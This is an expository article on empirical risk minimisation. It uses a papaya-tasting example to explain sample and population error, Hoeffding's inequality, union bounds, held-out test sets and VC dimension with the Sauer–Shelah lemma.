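# Empirical risk minimisation: why restricting the hypothesis class should make learning carry over to unseen data, and where the argument stops

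## The learning problem: sample error, population error and the class of hypotheses

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is a principle of statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when a rule inferred from examples will hold for other cases. The learner starts with a fixed collection of candidate rules, counts the mistakes each one makes on a sample of examples with known answers, and keeps a rule with the fewest. Vapnik (1991), in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, names least squares and maximum likelihood among the many older methods that follow this principle. He also describes a five-layer neural network that learned to read postal digits by minimising its error on 9,709 examples. The network then misread 5.1 per cent of new digits, while people misread about 2.5 per cent.

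Going from the old digits to the new ones requires an argument, and the classical one was developed in Moscow in the 1960s. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis began working together at the Institute of Control Sciences in 1962 and brought statistics into the work in March 1963, according to Gammerman and Vovk (2015), in *Alexey Chervonenkis's Bibliography*. Until the summer of 1966 they could prove guarantees only for a finite number of rules. They announced the general result in 1968, in a three-page note that Bottou (2013), in *In hindsight*, regards as the true beginning of the field. The probabilist Boris Gnedenko, who read the note for the journal, told them that their work was not statistics. They published full proofs in 1971.

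Valiant approached the subject from computer science in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). He asked which classes of logical rules a machine could learn in a feasible number of steps, from examples drawn from an arbitrary distribution, if the learned rule only had to be nearly correct with high probability. He did not use the term ERM, but his guarantee has much the same form. In 1986, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues connected the two lines of work through the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of rules is.

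### Tasting papayas

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) uses the example of a newcomer to a Pacific island who has never eaten a papaya and wants to predict from colour and softness which ones at the market will taste good. Each papaya is an input x, a pair of numbers between 0 and 1. The first number gives its colour, from dark green to dark brown, and the second its softness, from rock hard to mushy, so every papaya is a point in a square. Its label y is 1 if it tastes good and 0 if it does not. A hypothesis h is a rule that assigns 0 or 1 to every point in the square, including points that match no papaya the newcomer has tasted.

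The papayas in the market follow a probability distribution D over pairs (x, y), which the newcomer does not know. D determines how often fruit of a given colour and softness turns up, and how likely it is to taste good. Two papayas that look and feel the same can taste different, so this probability need not be 0 or 1, and there may be no perfect rule. The best possible rule labels a papaya good whenever fruit of that colour and softness is good at least half the time. No hypothesis can have a lower error rate than this rule's, which is called the Bayes error.

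The sample S consists of the m papayas (x₁, y₁), …, (xₘ, yₘ) that the newcomer buys and tastes. Learning theorists assume that these are independent draws from D and that future papayas come from the same D. Ten papayas from one crate are probably not independent draws, and someone who learns in June and shops in December may face a different D. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, call the assumption a substantial one about the uniformity of nature, though they add that the current dispute over neural networks does not depend on it. The theory assumes nothing else about D. A traditional statistician might assume that the data follow a normal curve, whereas learning theory restricts the rules the learner may choose from.

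### Two kinds of risk, and the rule that connects them

A loss function ℓ puts a number on how wrong a hypothesis is about one case. For good-or-bad judgements the usual loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. For a numerical prediction, such as a baby's birth weight from ultrasound measurements, it might be the squared difference between the predicted and the actual weight. The true risk of a hypothesis is its expected loss on a fresh case from D:

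L(h) = E[ℓ(h, (x, y))]

Its empirical risk is its average loss on the sample:

Lₛ(h) = (1/m) × [ℓ(h, (x₁, y₁)) + … + ℓ(h, (xₘ, yₘ))]

With the 0-or-1 loss, L(h) is the probability that h misjudges the next papaya, and Lₛ(h) is the share of the tasted papayas that it misjudges. Three mistakes in twenty give an empirical risk of 0.15. The newcomer can calculate Lₛ(h) for any rule, but can't calculate L(h) because it depends on D, which nobody on the island knows.

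Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) uses the sample error Lₛ(h), which the learner can calculate, as a substitute for the population error. The learner fixes a set of hypotheses H, called the hypothesis class, before seeing the data. ERM then returns hₛ, a member of H with the smallest sample error.

For papayas, H might be the set of rectangles, meaning all rules of the form "good if colour lies between a and b and softness lies between c and d". Experience with other fruit makes this a sensible guess. When some rectangle separates the good fruit from the bad without error, one way to carry out ERM is to choose the smallest rectangle that contains all the good papayas in the sample. Other rectangles will usually fit the sample just as well, and the definition of ERM does not specify which to choose. It also gives no method for finding a minimiser, which is computationally hard for some classes.

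### The lookup table

If H contains every function from the square to {0, 1}, ERM can fail completely, as an example from Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David shows. Papayas are spread evenly over the square, and the good ones are exactly those inside an inner square that covers half the area. The learner returns a lookup table, which gives the recorded label if a papaya's colour and softness exactly match those of one in the sample and labels every other papaya "bad".

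The table has an empirical risk of 0, so ERM can return it. Its true risk is 1/2. Colour and softness vary continuously, so a new papaya has zero probability of exactly matching a stored one. The table therefore labels every new papaya bad, and half of them are good. Tossing a coin for unfamiliar papayas also gives a true risk of 1/2. Both risks stay at 1/2 however many papayas the newcomer has tasted.

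Many other functions also have a sample error of 0. One marks out the true inner square and has a true risk of 0. Another labels the sample correctly but mislabels every other papaya, so its true risk is 1. Mixtures of the two can have any true risk in between, so with this class a sample error of 0 is compatible with any true risk.

Nobody would propose the lookup table as a theory of papayas, but the same rule can be written using a polynomial, as Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David ask their readers to show in an exercise. The product of the squared distances from a point x to each good papaya in the sample, with a minus sign in front, is a polynomial in colour and softness. It equals zero at each good papaya in the sample and is negative everywhere else, so the rule "good if the polynomial is at least zero" is exactly the lookup table. ERM over polynomials of unlimited degree may therefore return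 this rule.

Memorising can work when there are few kinds of papaya. If the newcomer recorded colour in four grades and softness in three, there would be only twelve kinds and 2¹² = 4,096 possible rules. A table with the majority verdict for each kind would do well after a few hundred tastings, because the newcomer would already have tasted nearly every new papaya's kind many times. Memorising fails on the continuous square because a finite sample covers none of its area.

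Rectangles, by comparison, cannot fit every sample. If three papayas lie on the diagonal of the square, the outer two good and the middle one bad, no rectangle fits them, because any rectangle that contains the outer two also contains the middle one. Fitting a large sample is therefore some evidence in a rectangle's favour, and in the simplest case one can work out how much by hand.

Suppose the good papayas are exactly those inside some true rectangle, and the learner returns the smallest rectangle around the good papayas in the sample. The learner's rectangle lies inside the true one, so its only mistakes are good papayas in the margin between the two. Suppose also that a strip runs along the inside of each edge of the true rectangle, and that a new papaya falls into any given strip with probability ε/4. If the sample includes a papaya from each of the four strips, the learner's rectangle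 reaches into all of them, so the margin lies within the strips and the true risk is at most ε. All m papayas miss a given strip with probability (1 − ε/4)ᵐ, so the chance that they miss at least one strip is at most 4(1 − ε/4)ᵐ. With m = 1,000 and ε = 0.018, this bound is less than 5 per cent. So with probability above 95 per cent, a thousand tastings produce a rectangle that misjudges fewer than 2 new papayas in 100, however papayas are spread over the square. When they are spread evenly, the lookup table still misjudges 50 in 100 after a thousand tastings.

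### Generalisation gap, estimation error, approximation error

In that calculation we assumed that some rectangle is exactly right. On a real island probably no rectangle is, and then it matters which kind of error we mean.

The generalisation gap of a hypothesis is L(h) − Lₛ(h), its true risk minus its empirical risk. (Sterkenburg and colleagues take the absolute value.) The approximation error is the true risk of the best hypothesis in the class, the minimum of L(h) over H. The estimation error is what the learner loses by ending up with hₛ in place of that best hypothesis, so it equals L(hₛ) minus the approximation error. It follows at once that

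L(hₛ) = approximation error + estimation error

The gap is the difference between one hypothesis's population error and its sample error, whereas the estimation error is the difference between the population errors of two hypotheses. The gap is therefore not a term in this sum. The table below gives all three for the even-spread papayas and a sample of 1,000. The figures for rectangles hold with probability above 95 per cent.

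| Hypothesis class | Rule returned | Empirical risk | True risk | Generalisation gap | Approximation error | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only "every papaya is bad" | That rule | About 0.5 | 0.5 | About 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rectangles | Smallest rectangle around the good fruit | 0 | Under 0.02 | Under 0.02 | 0 | Under 0.02 |
| All functions | Lookup table | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

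The rule "every papaya is bad" has a negligible gap between sample error and population error, but it is no more useful than tossing a coin. On a thousand papayas its share of mistakes will almost certainly fall between 45 and 55 per cent, close to the true 50. Its estimation error is zero because the class contains no other rule. The small gap is still useful because, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, a learner who has picked a bad class will probably see it in the sample when sample error tracks population error. A newcomer who finds half the sample misjudged knows to look for another rule, a warning that the newcomer with the lookup table doesn't get.

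The gap can also be large when the estimation error is zero. Suppose one papaya in ten, at random, tastes the opposite of what its position in the square suggests, so that the best possible rule errs 10 per cent of the time. Let H again contain all functions, and take the rule that repeats the recorded verdicts at the sampled points and follows the inner square everywhere else. Its empirical risk is 0 and its true risk is 0.1, so the gap is 0.1, but its estimation error is zero because no rule does better on new papayas.

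The approximation error does not depend on the sample, so more data does not reduce it. Enlarging the class can lower it but never raise it. The estimation error generally shrinks with more data and tends to grow with the class, which is why the learner cannot just take the largest class available. Some authors subtract the Bayes error from the approximation error and keep the same name for what remains. In the example with the odd papayas, the approximation error of the class of all functions is 0.1 on the definition above and 0 on theirs.

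### The thesis

The classical thesis is that if H is restricted, and the sample is large enough for H's remaining flexibility, then the empirical risk of the hypothesis that ERM returns is close to its true risk. The guarantee holds only with some probability 1 − δ, because the sample may be unlucky. If 70 per cent of the island's papayas are good, five tastings will all be bad about once in 400 tries, and ERM may then return "every papaya is bad", which is wrong 70 per cent of the time. Even a typical sample misses fine detail, so the two risks agree only to within some margin ε. The thesis is therefore that for any ε and δ the learner chooses, there is a sample size, dependent on H but not on D, beyond which the two risks differ by at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The standard proof establishes uniform convergence, meaning that the two risks are close for every member of H at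 once.

Vapnik states the condition on sample size as the ratio of the number of examples to the capacity of the class. When this ratio is large, a low error on the sample makes a low error on new cases probable. When it is small, he warns, even zero error on the sample does not guarantee a low error on new cases.

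## Why one good score proves little: testing one hypothesis and choosing among many

The simplest class to which this thesis applies contains one hypothesis. Suppose a friend on the island gives the newcomer a rule before the first tasting, such as "good if softness is above 0.6". The newcomer buys m papayas, tastes them and counts the rule's mistakes. In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published an inequality that limits how misleading this count can be. For a hypothesis h that the learner fixed before drawing the sample, and a loss between 0 and 1,

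P(|Lₛ(h) − L(h)| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²)

The probability here is over the draw of the sample. To keep it at or below δ, the newcomer needs m ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) tastings. With ε = δ = 0.05, that is 738. If the friend's rule misjudges 15 per cent of 738 papayas, the newcomer can be 95 per cent confident that it misjudges between 10 and 20 per cent of the papayas that D produces.

The figure of 738 does not depend on D, on the size of the island's harvest or on how complicated the rule is. Testing a rule with a million adjustable numbers also takes only 738 cases, provided someone set all the numbers before the tasting began.

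### Where the inequality comes from

Kloft (2013), in *Lecture Notes on Statistical Learning Theory*, derives Hoeffding's inequality from Markov's inequality. According to Markov's, a quantity that is never negative reaches t or more with probability at most its expected value divided by t. Let Zᵢ be the loss on case i minus L(h), so that each Zᵢ has an expected value of 0. The empirical risk exceeds the true risk by ε or more exactly when Z₁ + … + Zₘ ≥ mε. For any positive number s, that is the same event as exp(s(Z₁ + … + Zₘ)) ≥ exp(smε), so Markov's inequality gives

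P(Lₛ(h) − L(h) ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−smε) × E[exp(sZ₁) × … × exp(sZₘ)]

Because the cases are independent, the expected value of the product equals the product of the expected values. Hoeffding showed that each of these expected values is at most exp(s²/8) when the loss stays within an interval of length 1. The right-hand side is then at most exp(ms²/8 − smε). Setting s = 4ε minimises this bound, giving exp(−2mε²). The same calculation with the signs reversed bounds the probability of a sample on which the rule looks too good, and adding the two bounds gives the factor 2.

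The margin ε is squared because chance errors partly cancel in an average. The average of m independent losses typically differs from its expected value by an amount proportional to 1/√m, so halving the margin requires four times as many cases. Testing one fixed rule takes 738 cases for a margin of 0.05, 2,952 for 0.025 and 18,445 for 0.01.

### A thousand coin-flippers

Suppose the newcomer now has a thousand friends who know nothing about papayas and judge each fruit by tossing a coin, so each has a true risk of 1/2. After ten papayas, any given friend has a perfect record with probability 1/1,024, or about 0.1 per cent, but the probability that at least one of the thousand does is over 60 per cent. If one does, ERM returns that friend, who will still misjudge about half of later papayas. Yaser Abu-Mostafa of Caltech uses this calculation, with a thousand fair coins, to show his students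 why Hoeffding's inequality does not carry over from one hypothesis to many.

Even after tasting 738 papayas, on average three or four of the thousand friends will misjudge fewer than 45 per cent of them, and ERM will pick the luckiest. Hoeffding's inequality still holds for each friend taken singly, but it does not apply to hₛ, because the sample determined which friend hₛ is. *Testing for Overfitting* (Schmidt, 2025) explains that the order matters. A model's losses on the sample are independent draws from a single distribution if the model is chosen before the sample, but generally not if the learner fits the model to the sample. Georgia Tech's lecture slides *First model of learning* call the first case verification and the second learning.

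Hoeffding's inequality establishes pointwise convergence, meaning that for each h in H taken separately, the gap between the two risks is probably small. ERM needs uniform convergence, meaning that the gap is probably small for every h in H at once. Kloft warns students not to confuse the two and gives the functions xⁿ as an example. For any fixed x between 0 and 1 (1 itself excluded), xⁿ shrinks to 0 as n grows, but at every n there is some x in that range for which xⁿ is still close to 1. The class of all functions on the papaya square behaves in the same way. After 738 tastings, any one function that the newcomer fixed in advance probably has a gap below 0.05. But for every sample, however large, the class contains a lookup table built from that sample with a gap of 1/2.

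### The union bound

For a finite class, an elementary fact of probability closes the distance between the two statements. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. This is the union bound, and it holds whether or not the events are independent of each other. Let the events be "hypothesis h has a gap larger than ε", one for each h in H. Each has a probability of at most 2 exp(−2mε²), and there are |H| of them, so

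P(some h in H has |Lₛ(h) − L(h)| > ε) ≤ 2|H| exp(−2mε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the finite-class theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

|Lₛ(h) − L(h)| ≤ √((ln|H| + ln(2/δ))/(2m))

ERM chooses its hypothesis from H, so the bound covers whichever one it returns. Solving the bound for m gives the sample sizes below, all for δ = 0.05.

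| Class | Number of hypotheses | Cases for a margin of 0.05 | Cases for a margin of 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule | 1 | 738 | 2,952 |
| A thousand rules | 1,000 | 2,120 | 8,478 |
| A million rules | 1,000,000 | 3,501 | 14,004 |
| Rectangles whose four edges are 64-bit numbers | 2²⁵⁶ | 36,227 | 144,908 |
| Every labelling of 10,000 inputs | 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | About 1.39 million | About 5.55 million |

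Going from a thousand rules to a million requires only 1,381 more cases, because the bound in Hoeffding's inequality shrinks exponentially with the number of cases. At a margin of 0.05, each further case multiplies the bound on a hypothesis's chance of misleading the learner by exp(−0.005), a cut of about half a per cent, so 139 further cases halve it. Doubling the class therefore requires 139 more cases, however large the class already is. Chebyshev's inequality, which is weaker because it uses only the variance of the average, requires 2,000 cases for one rule, compared with 738 for Hoeffding's. But its bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of cases, so for a thousand rules the union bound would require 2 million cases instead of 2,120.

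The logarithm does not help when the class contains every labelling. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to label 10,000 inputs, and the logarithm of that number is proportional to 10,000. The theorem guarantees a margin of 0.05 only once the learner has seen each input 139 times on average, by which point it could have memorised the answers. With 3,000 cases, the formula gives a margin above 1, which rules out nothing.

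The rectangles in the table form a finite class only because a computer stores numbers with limited precision. Ng, in *CS229 Lecture notes*, counts classifiers with d adjustable numbers the same way but finds this not entirely satisfying, because the same set of classifiers can be described with twice as many numbers. The union bound is also loose here, because it adds up the failure probabilities as if no two hypotheses ever failed on the same sample, whereas nearly identical rectangles almost always fail together. Infinite classes therefore need a better measure than the number of hypotheses. The learner can also divide the permitted failure probability unequally, instead of giving each hypothesis δ/|H|, which leads to a different family of methods.

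### From a small gap to a good choice

The theorem limits the distance between the two risks of a hypothesis, but the newcomer also wants to know whether another rule in the class would have been much better. Let h* be the member of H with the lowest true risk. If every gap is at most ε, then

L(hₛ) ≤ Lₛ(hₛ) + ε ≤ Lₛ(h*) + ε ≤ L(h*) + 2ε

The chosen hypothesis has a gap of at most ε, so L(hₛ) ≤ Lₛ(hₛ) + ε. ERM picks a hypothesis with the lowest empirical risk in the class, so Lₛ(hₛ) ≤ Lₛ(h*). The best hypothesis also has a gap of at most ε, so Lₛ(h*) ≤ L(h*) + ε. The estimation error, L(hₛ) − L(h*), is therefore at most 2ε. With 2,120 papayas and a thousand rules, the newcomer's rule has a risk within 10 percentage points of the best rule's, and getting within 5 points takes 8,478 papayas.

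The chain uses a small gap in two places, and each needs a different guarantee. For hₛ, the danger is that the sample makes a hypothesis look better than it is. Since hₛ could be any member of the class, the guarantee has to hold for all of them. It can be one-sided, because a true risk lower than it looked does no harm at this step. The one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality drops the factor 2, so a thousand rules need 1,981 cases instead of 2,120. For h*, the danger is that the sample makes it look worse than it is, so that ERM passes it over. But h* depends only on D and H, so it is fixed before the sample is drawn, and Hoeffding's inequality for one rule covers it without a union bound.

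Treating the two steps separately, with half of δ for each, gives a tighter bound. For 2,120 cases, the margin is 0.05 for the thousand rules and about 0.03 for h*, so ERM comes within 8 percentage points of the best rule instead of 10.

It also explains why underfitting is easier to notice than overfitting. Since Lₛ(hₛ) ≤ Lₛ(h*), a high empirical risk for hₛ means that h*, the best rule in the class, also did badly on the sample, and a single fixed rule rarely does much worse on the sample than in the population. If even the best-fitting rule misjudges 40 per cent of 2,120 papayas, the newcomer can conclude that every rule in the class probably misjudges at least 37 per cent of all papayas. This conclusion needs no restriction on H, whereas a low empirical risk supports a conclusion about unseen data only if the class is limited. Schmidt likewise says that performance on the training data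 can reveal underfitting but cannot by itself reveal overfitting.

### When some hypothesis is perfect

Far fewer cases are needed if some member of H makes no mistakes. ERM then returns a hypothesis with an empirical risk of 0, and it goes wrong only if some hypothesis with a true risk above ε gets every case in the sample right. Such a hypothesis judges one random papaya correctly with probability below 1 − ε, and all m of them with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most exp(−εm). By the union bound, the chance that any such hypothesis gets the whole sample right is at most |H| exp(−εm). This is at most δ when m ≥ ln(|H|/δ)/ε. For a thousand hypotheses and ε = δ = 0.05, 199 cases are enough.

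The fair comparison is with 8,478, the number of examples that brings the estimation error below 0.05 when we can't assume that a perfect rule exists. With that assumption, the number of examples needed grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε², because a single mistake is enough to eliminate a rule. It is much harder to tell a rule that errs 30 per cent of the time from one that errs 25 per cent, because both make many mistakes and their scores fluctuate.

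The step that bounds the chance of a bad hypothesis surviving does not assume that the class contains a perfect one. So if a learner with a thousand rules finds one that fits 199 cases without a mistake, we can be 95 per cent confident that the rule's true risk is at most 0.05.

### Independent draws from one distribution

In a footnote, Ng ranks independent draws and a shared distribution as the most important assumptions of this framework. The proof used independence to turn the expected value of a product into a product of expected values. Suppose the newcomer buys 20 crates of 50 papayas, and all the fruit in a crate comes from one tree and looks and tastes the same. The newcomer has tasted 1,000 papayas but made only 20 independent observations. For one fixed rule, the formula with m = 1,000 gives a margin of 0.04, while the correct margin, with m = 20, is 0.30. Tasting more papayas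 from the same crates does not reduce the correct margin. Hospital data with many scans per patient have the same problem.

An exercise in *Understanding Machine Learning* shows that, when a perfect rule exists, the cases do not all have to come from the same distribution. If each papaya is drawn independently but from a different market, the bound |H| exp(−εm) still holds, with the true risk now measured on the average of the markets' distributions. A newcomer who samples ten markets equally therefore has a guarantee for the ten markets taken together, but not for any one of them.

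The guarantee does not cover distribution shift, where future papayas come from a different distribution than the sample. Suppose a rule misjudges every green papaya and gets all the others right. If 2 per cent of papayas are green in June and 40 per cent in December, the rule's true risk rises from 0.02 to 0.40. A larger June sample would only measure the 0.02 more precisely. With a loss between 0 and 1, the risk can change by at most the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. Here the probability that a papaya is green differs by 0.38, which is exactly how much the risk rises. The finite-class theorem does not limit how much the two distributions differ, so the newcomer would need to know something about December's papayas.

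### Losses without a limit, and minimisers out of reach

If the loss ranges from a to b instead of from 0 to 1, the exponent in Hoeffding's inequality becomes −2mε²/(b − a)², and the required sample grows with the square of the range. Suppose one papaya in 10,000 is poisonous, and the loss from eating it is 10,000 times the loss of 1 from eating a bad-tasting one. Poison alone then adds 1 to the true risk of the rule "eat everything". About 93 per cent of samples of 738 papayas contain no poisonous one, and in those samples poison adds nothing to the empirical risk. Hoeffding's inequality still holds, but it requires about 74 billion cases for a margin of 0.05. If the loss has no upper limit, the inequality gives no sample size, and one needs other assumptions, for example about the variance of the loss.

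The argument also assumes that the learner can find a minimiser. *Understanding Machine Learning* considers all C++ programs of at most 1,000 bits. At a margin of 0.05 this class needs only about 139,000 cases, but checking the programs one by one means running 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, far more than any computer could run. Rectangles are easy in two dimensions, even when no rectangle is perfect, because at most four of the tasted papayas determine the edges that matter and the newcomer can try every choice of four. The number of choices grows exponentially with the number of measurements per papaya. With many measurements, finding the best rectangle is NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance in a reasonable time.

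A larger class can sometimes be easier to search. One example in the book is the class of rules with three alternative checklists, in which an input qualifies if it meets every condition on at least one list. Finding a rule of this form that fits the data is hard even when a perfect one exists. But a learner can rewrite any such rule as one long checklist with items of the form "u or v or w", and fitting a long checklist is easy. The class of long checklists is larger, so with n yes-or-no measurements, the sample size needed grows with n³ instead of n.

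Practical learners often return a rule whose empirical risk is low but not the lowest in H. Uniform convergence still applies, because it covers every member of H, however the learner arrived at it. If the rule's empirical risk is η above the minimum, its true risk is at most 2ε + η above the best in the class, rather than 2ε.

### A class fixed before the data

The remaining premise is easy to violate without noticing. Suppose the newcomer tastes 738 papayas, writes down the lookup table for them, and only then declares that H contains this table and nothing else. The class has one member and the empirical risk is 0, so the formula for one hypothesis gives a true risk of at most 0.05. On the evenly spread island, the true risk is actually 0.50. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, remark that many students think of this trick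 when they first meet the theory. In their own, subtler example, they build a class of 361 formulas around the leading terms of one that already fits the data. This class is the same size as the class of straight lines they compare it with, so you cannot tell from its size that they built it after seeing the data.

The union bound has to cover every hypothesis the learner might have returned on some other sample. Someone who looks at a plot of the data before choosing between rectangles and circles has used a class that contains both, and perhaps also the ellipses a different plot would have suggested. The set the bound must cover can also be smaller than H. Tang (2026), in *Machine Learning*, points out that H can be very large if the algorithm can reach only a limited part of it, for example because it takes a limited number of steps.

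Testing on fresh data restores the premise that the hypotheses were fixed before the data were seen. Suppose the newcomer has trained 20 models on the papayas tasted so far, by whatever methods, and then tastes a new batch, known as a held-out set. For that batch, the models are a class of 20 fixed hypotheses, so about 1,340 papayas (ln(2 × 20/0.05)/(2 × 0.05²)) are enough to estimate all 20 error rates to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. It does not matter how flexible the original class was or how badly the models overfitted their training data. Even the lookup table is harmless here, since tasting the new batch will show that it misjudges half of the papayas.

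People often divide their data into three parts, one to train the models, one to choose among them (the validation set) and one to measure the winner (the test set). The winner's validation score tends to be too favourable, because it was chosen for its low score. On the test set the winner is a single fixed hypothesis, so 738 cases are enough. The validation and test sets take data away from training. Cross-validation saves data by dividing the sample into parts, leaving out each part in turn, training on the rest and averaging the errors on the parts left out. It often works well, but the proof above does not cover it, because the models share most of their training data. *Understanding Machine Learning* gives an artificial example in which it fails. The labels are fair coin tosses. If the training sample has an odd number of 1s, the learner always predicts 1, and otherwise it always predicts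 0. Leaving out one case at a time gives an estimated error of either 0 or 1, depending on the sample, while the true error is always 1/2.

### Using the same test set again

A held-out set counts as unseen data only as long as nobody adapts a model to it. Schmidt notes that choosing a model's settings by their validation score brings back the problem of ordinary training, since the data have again helped to pick the hypothesis. If the developer finished a thousand models beforehand, the union bound accounts for this with a modest 2,120 cases. The developer needs many more cases if they build each model after seeing how the last one scored.

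Suppose a developer submits a thousand models in turn and learns after each one only whether it beat the previous best. The developer's next model depends on the answers so far. There are 2ᵏ possible sequences of k answers, so the thousand rounds could involve any of almost 2¹⁰⁰⁰ models, and the test set helps to determine which. A union bound over all of them requires about 139,000 test cases. The number of cases needed now grows in proportion to the number of rounds, rather than with its logarithm as it would if the models were fixed in advance.

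Researchers have found ways to get by with fewer held-out cases. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that Dwork and colleagues designed mechanisms that add noise to the reported scores and can support quadratically more queries than the standard method in the worst case. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes the principle as letting analysts use the held-out set only through a differentially private algorithm, one whose answers barely change if any single case changes. Blum and Hardt showed that better bounds are possible if analysts only check whether they have improved on the best model so far and ignore the models that did not improve. If at most ten of the answers in the developer's thousand rounds were "better", there are far fewer possible histories, so about 12,400 cases are enough.

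Reusing a test set seems to do less damage in practice than the worst case allows. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) examined over a hundred competitions on the platform Kaggle, where entrants repeatedly see their scores on one held-out set but are finally ranked on another, used only once. They compared the two rankings and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* cites a similar result for MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, where Yadav and Bottou released a new test set and observed no overfitting. On another benchmark, newer models that had done better on the old test set also did better on a new one, though their developers had had more time to adapt to the old one. This is evidence that the models kept their order, but their error rates may still have changed.

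The paper's title gives one reason the damage is mild: the models are similar. Models that make nearly the same mistakes score too high or too low on the same test sets, so testing a thousand of them creates far fewer chances of a misleading score than the union bound allows for. But this applies only to reusing a test set. Even an unused test set from June can't show how the data will have changed by December, and Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, lists poor transfer to the real world among the standing complaints about benchmarks.

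## How rigidity is measured: labellings, VC dimension and random signs

The union bound doesn't help with an infinite class, even a very simple one. An example is the class of rules "good if softness is at least a", where a can be any number between 0 and 1. There are infinitely many of these rules, so ln|H| is infinite and the finite-class theorem gives no sample size.

On any particular sample, though, most of these rules give the same verdicts as others. Suppose the newcomer has tasted 100 papayas, all of different softness, and none has a softness between 0.61 and 0.62. Then the thresholds 0.612 and 0.618 give the same verdict on every papaya. As the threshold a increases from 0 to 1, a verdict changes only when a passes the softness of one of the 100 papayas, so the infinitely many thresholds produce only 101 different sets of verdicts. Learning theorists call each such set a labelling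 of the sample.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, replaced the number of hypotheses with a count of labellings. Their growth function, written Π(m) here, is the largest number of different labellings that the class can produce on any m inputs. It never exceeds 2ᵐ, the number of ways to label m inputs good or bad. It is m + 1 for thresholds and 2ᵐ for the class of all functions, which contains a function for each labelling.

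### Shattering and the VC dimension

A class shatters a set of inputs if it produces every possible labelling of them. The VC dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinite if there is no largest one. Proving that a class has VC dimension d therefore means finding one set of d inputs that it shatters and showing that it shatters no set of d + 1.

Thresholds shatter a single papaya of softness 0.5, since a = 0.4 makes it good and a = 0.6 makes it bad. They can't shatter two, because no threshold calls the harder papaya good and the softer one bad. Their VC dimension is 1. (Some textbooks give 2 for one-dimensional classifiers, as MIT's *Learnability and VC Dimension* does, because they also allow rules that call the harder fruit good.)

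Interval rules, which call a papaya good if its softness lies between a and b, shatter two papayas of different softness because an interval can contain both, either one or neither. They can't shatter three, because any interval that contains the hardest and the softest also contains the one in the middle. The VC dimension is therefore 2.

Suppose the newcomer now uses both colour and softness, drawing a straight line across the square and calling everything on one side good. If three papayas form a triangle, a line can separate any one corner from the other two, or leave all three on the same side. Since either side can be called good, this produces all 2³ = 8 labellings. For any four papayas, lines can't produce all 16 labellings. If one papaya lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, or on its edge, no line separates it from them, because any side of a line that contains all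 three corners contains the whole triangle. If the four papayas are the corners of a quadrilateral, no line can make two opposite corners good and the other two bad, because the diagonals cross and the crossing point would have to lie on both the good side and the bad side. The VC dimension of lines in the plane is therefore 3. With n measurements per papaya, it is n + 1.

Lines don't shatter every set of three. If three papayas lie in a row, no line separates the middle one from the outer two. That doesn't reduce the VC dimension, which requires the class to shatter only one set of the given size.

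Axis-aligned rectangles have VC dimension 4. They shatter four papayas arranged in a diamond, but they can't shatter any five. A rectangle that contains the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest of five papayas contains all five, so no rectangle produces the labelling in which one of the remaining papayas is bad and the rest are good.

| Class | VC dimension | Most labellings of m inputs | Most labellings of 100 inputs |
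|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 1 | m + 1 | 101 |
| Intervals | 2 | m(m + 1)/2 + 1 | 5,051 |
| Lines in the plane | 3 | m² − m + 2 | 9,902 |
| All functions | Infinite | 2ᵐ | About 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

Sterkenburg (2024) stresses in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* that capacity in this sense is a property of a class, not of any single rule. The rule "good if softness is at least 0.6" belongs to the class of thresholds, the class of intervals and the class of all functions, so the VC dimension that applies depends on which other rules the learner could have chosen.

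### From exponential to polynomial

The table has a large jump between lines and all functions, and there is nothing in between. A growth function either equals 2ᵐ for every m or, from some point on, grows no faster than a power of m. The precise form of this fact is the Sauer–Shelah lemma. If the VC dimension is d, then

Π(m) ≤ C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i inputs out of m. For d = 3 and m = 100, the sum is 1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 = 166,751. There are about 10³⁰ possible labellings of 100 points, and a class that fails to shatter any set of four can produce at most 166,751 of them. Lines in the plane produce far fewer still, while intervals produce exactly as many as the lemma allows for d = 2.

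Sutherland (2025), in *Growth Functions and VC Dimension*, derives the lemma from Pajor's result that, on any finite set of inputs, a class produces at most as many labellings as it shatters subsets. The empty subset counts, since every class shatters it. On three papayas, the thresholds produce four labellings and shatter four subsets, the empty one and the three single papayas. A class of VC dimension d shatters no subset with more than d members, so it produces at most as many labellings as there are subsets with d members or fewer, which is the sum in the lemma.

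Pajor's result follows by splitting the class in two. Some hypotheses disagree on an input x, so we can put those that call x good in one part and those that call it bad in the other. The parts never produce the same labelling, so their counts add up to the count for the whole class. Each part produces fewer labellings than the whole class, so by induction the result holds for each part. Adding the two bounds counts a subset T twice if both parts shatter it. But then the whole class shatters both T and T with x added, and neither part shatters the larger subset because its members all agree on x. The larger subset therefore makes up for the second count of T.

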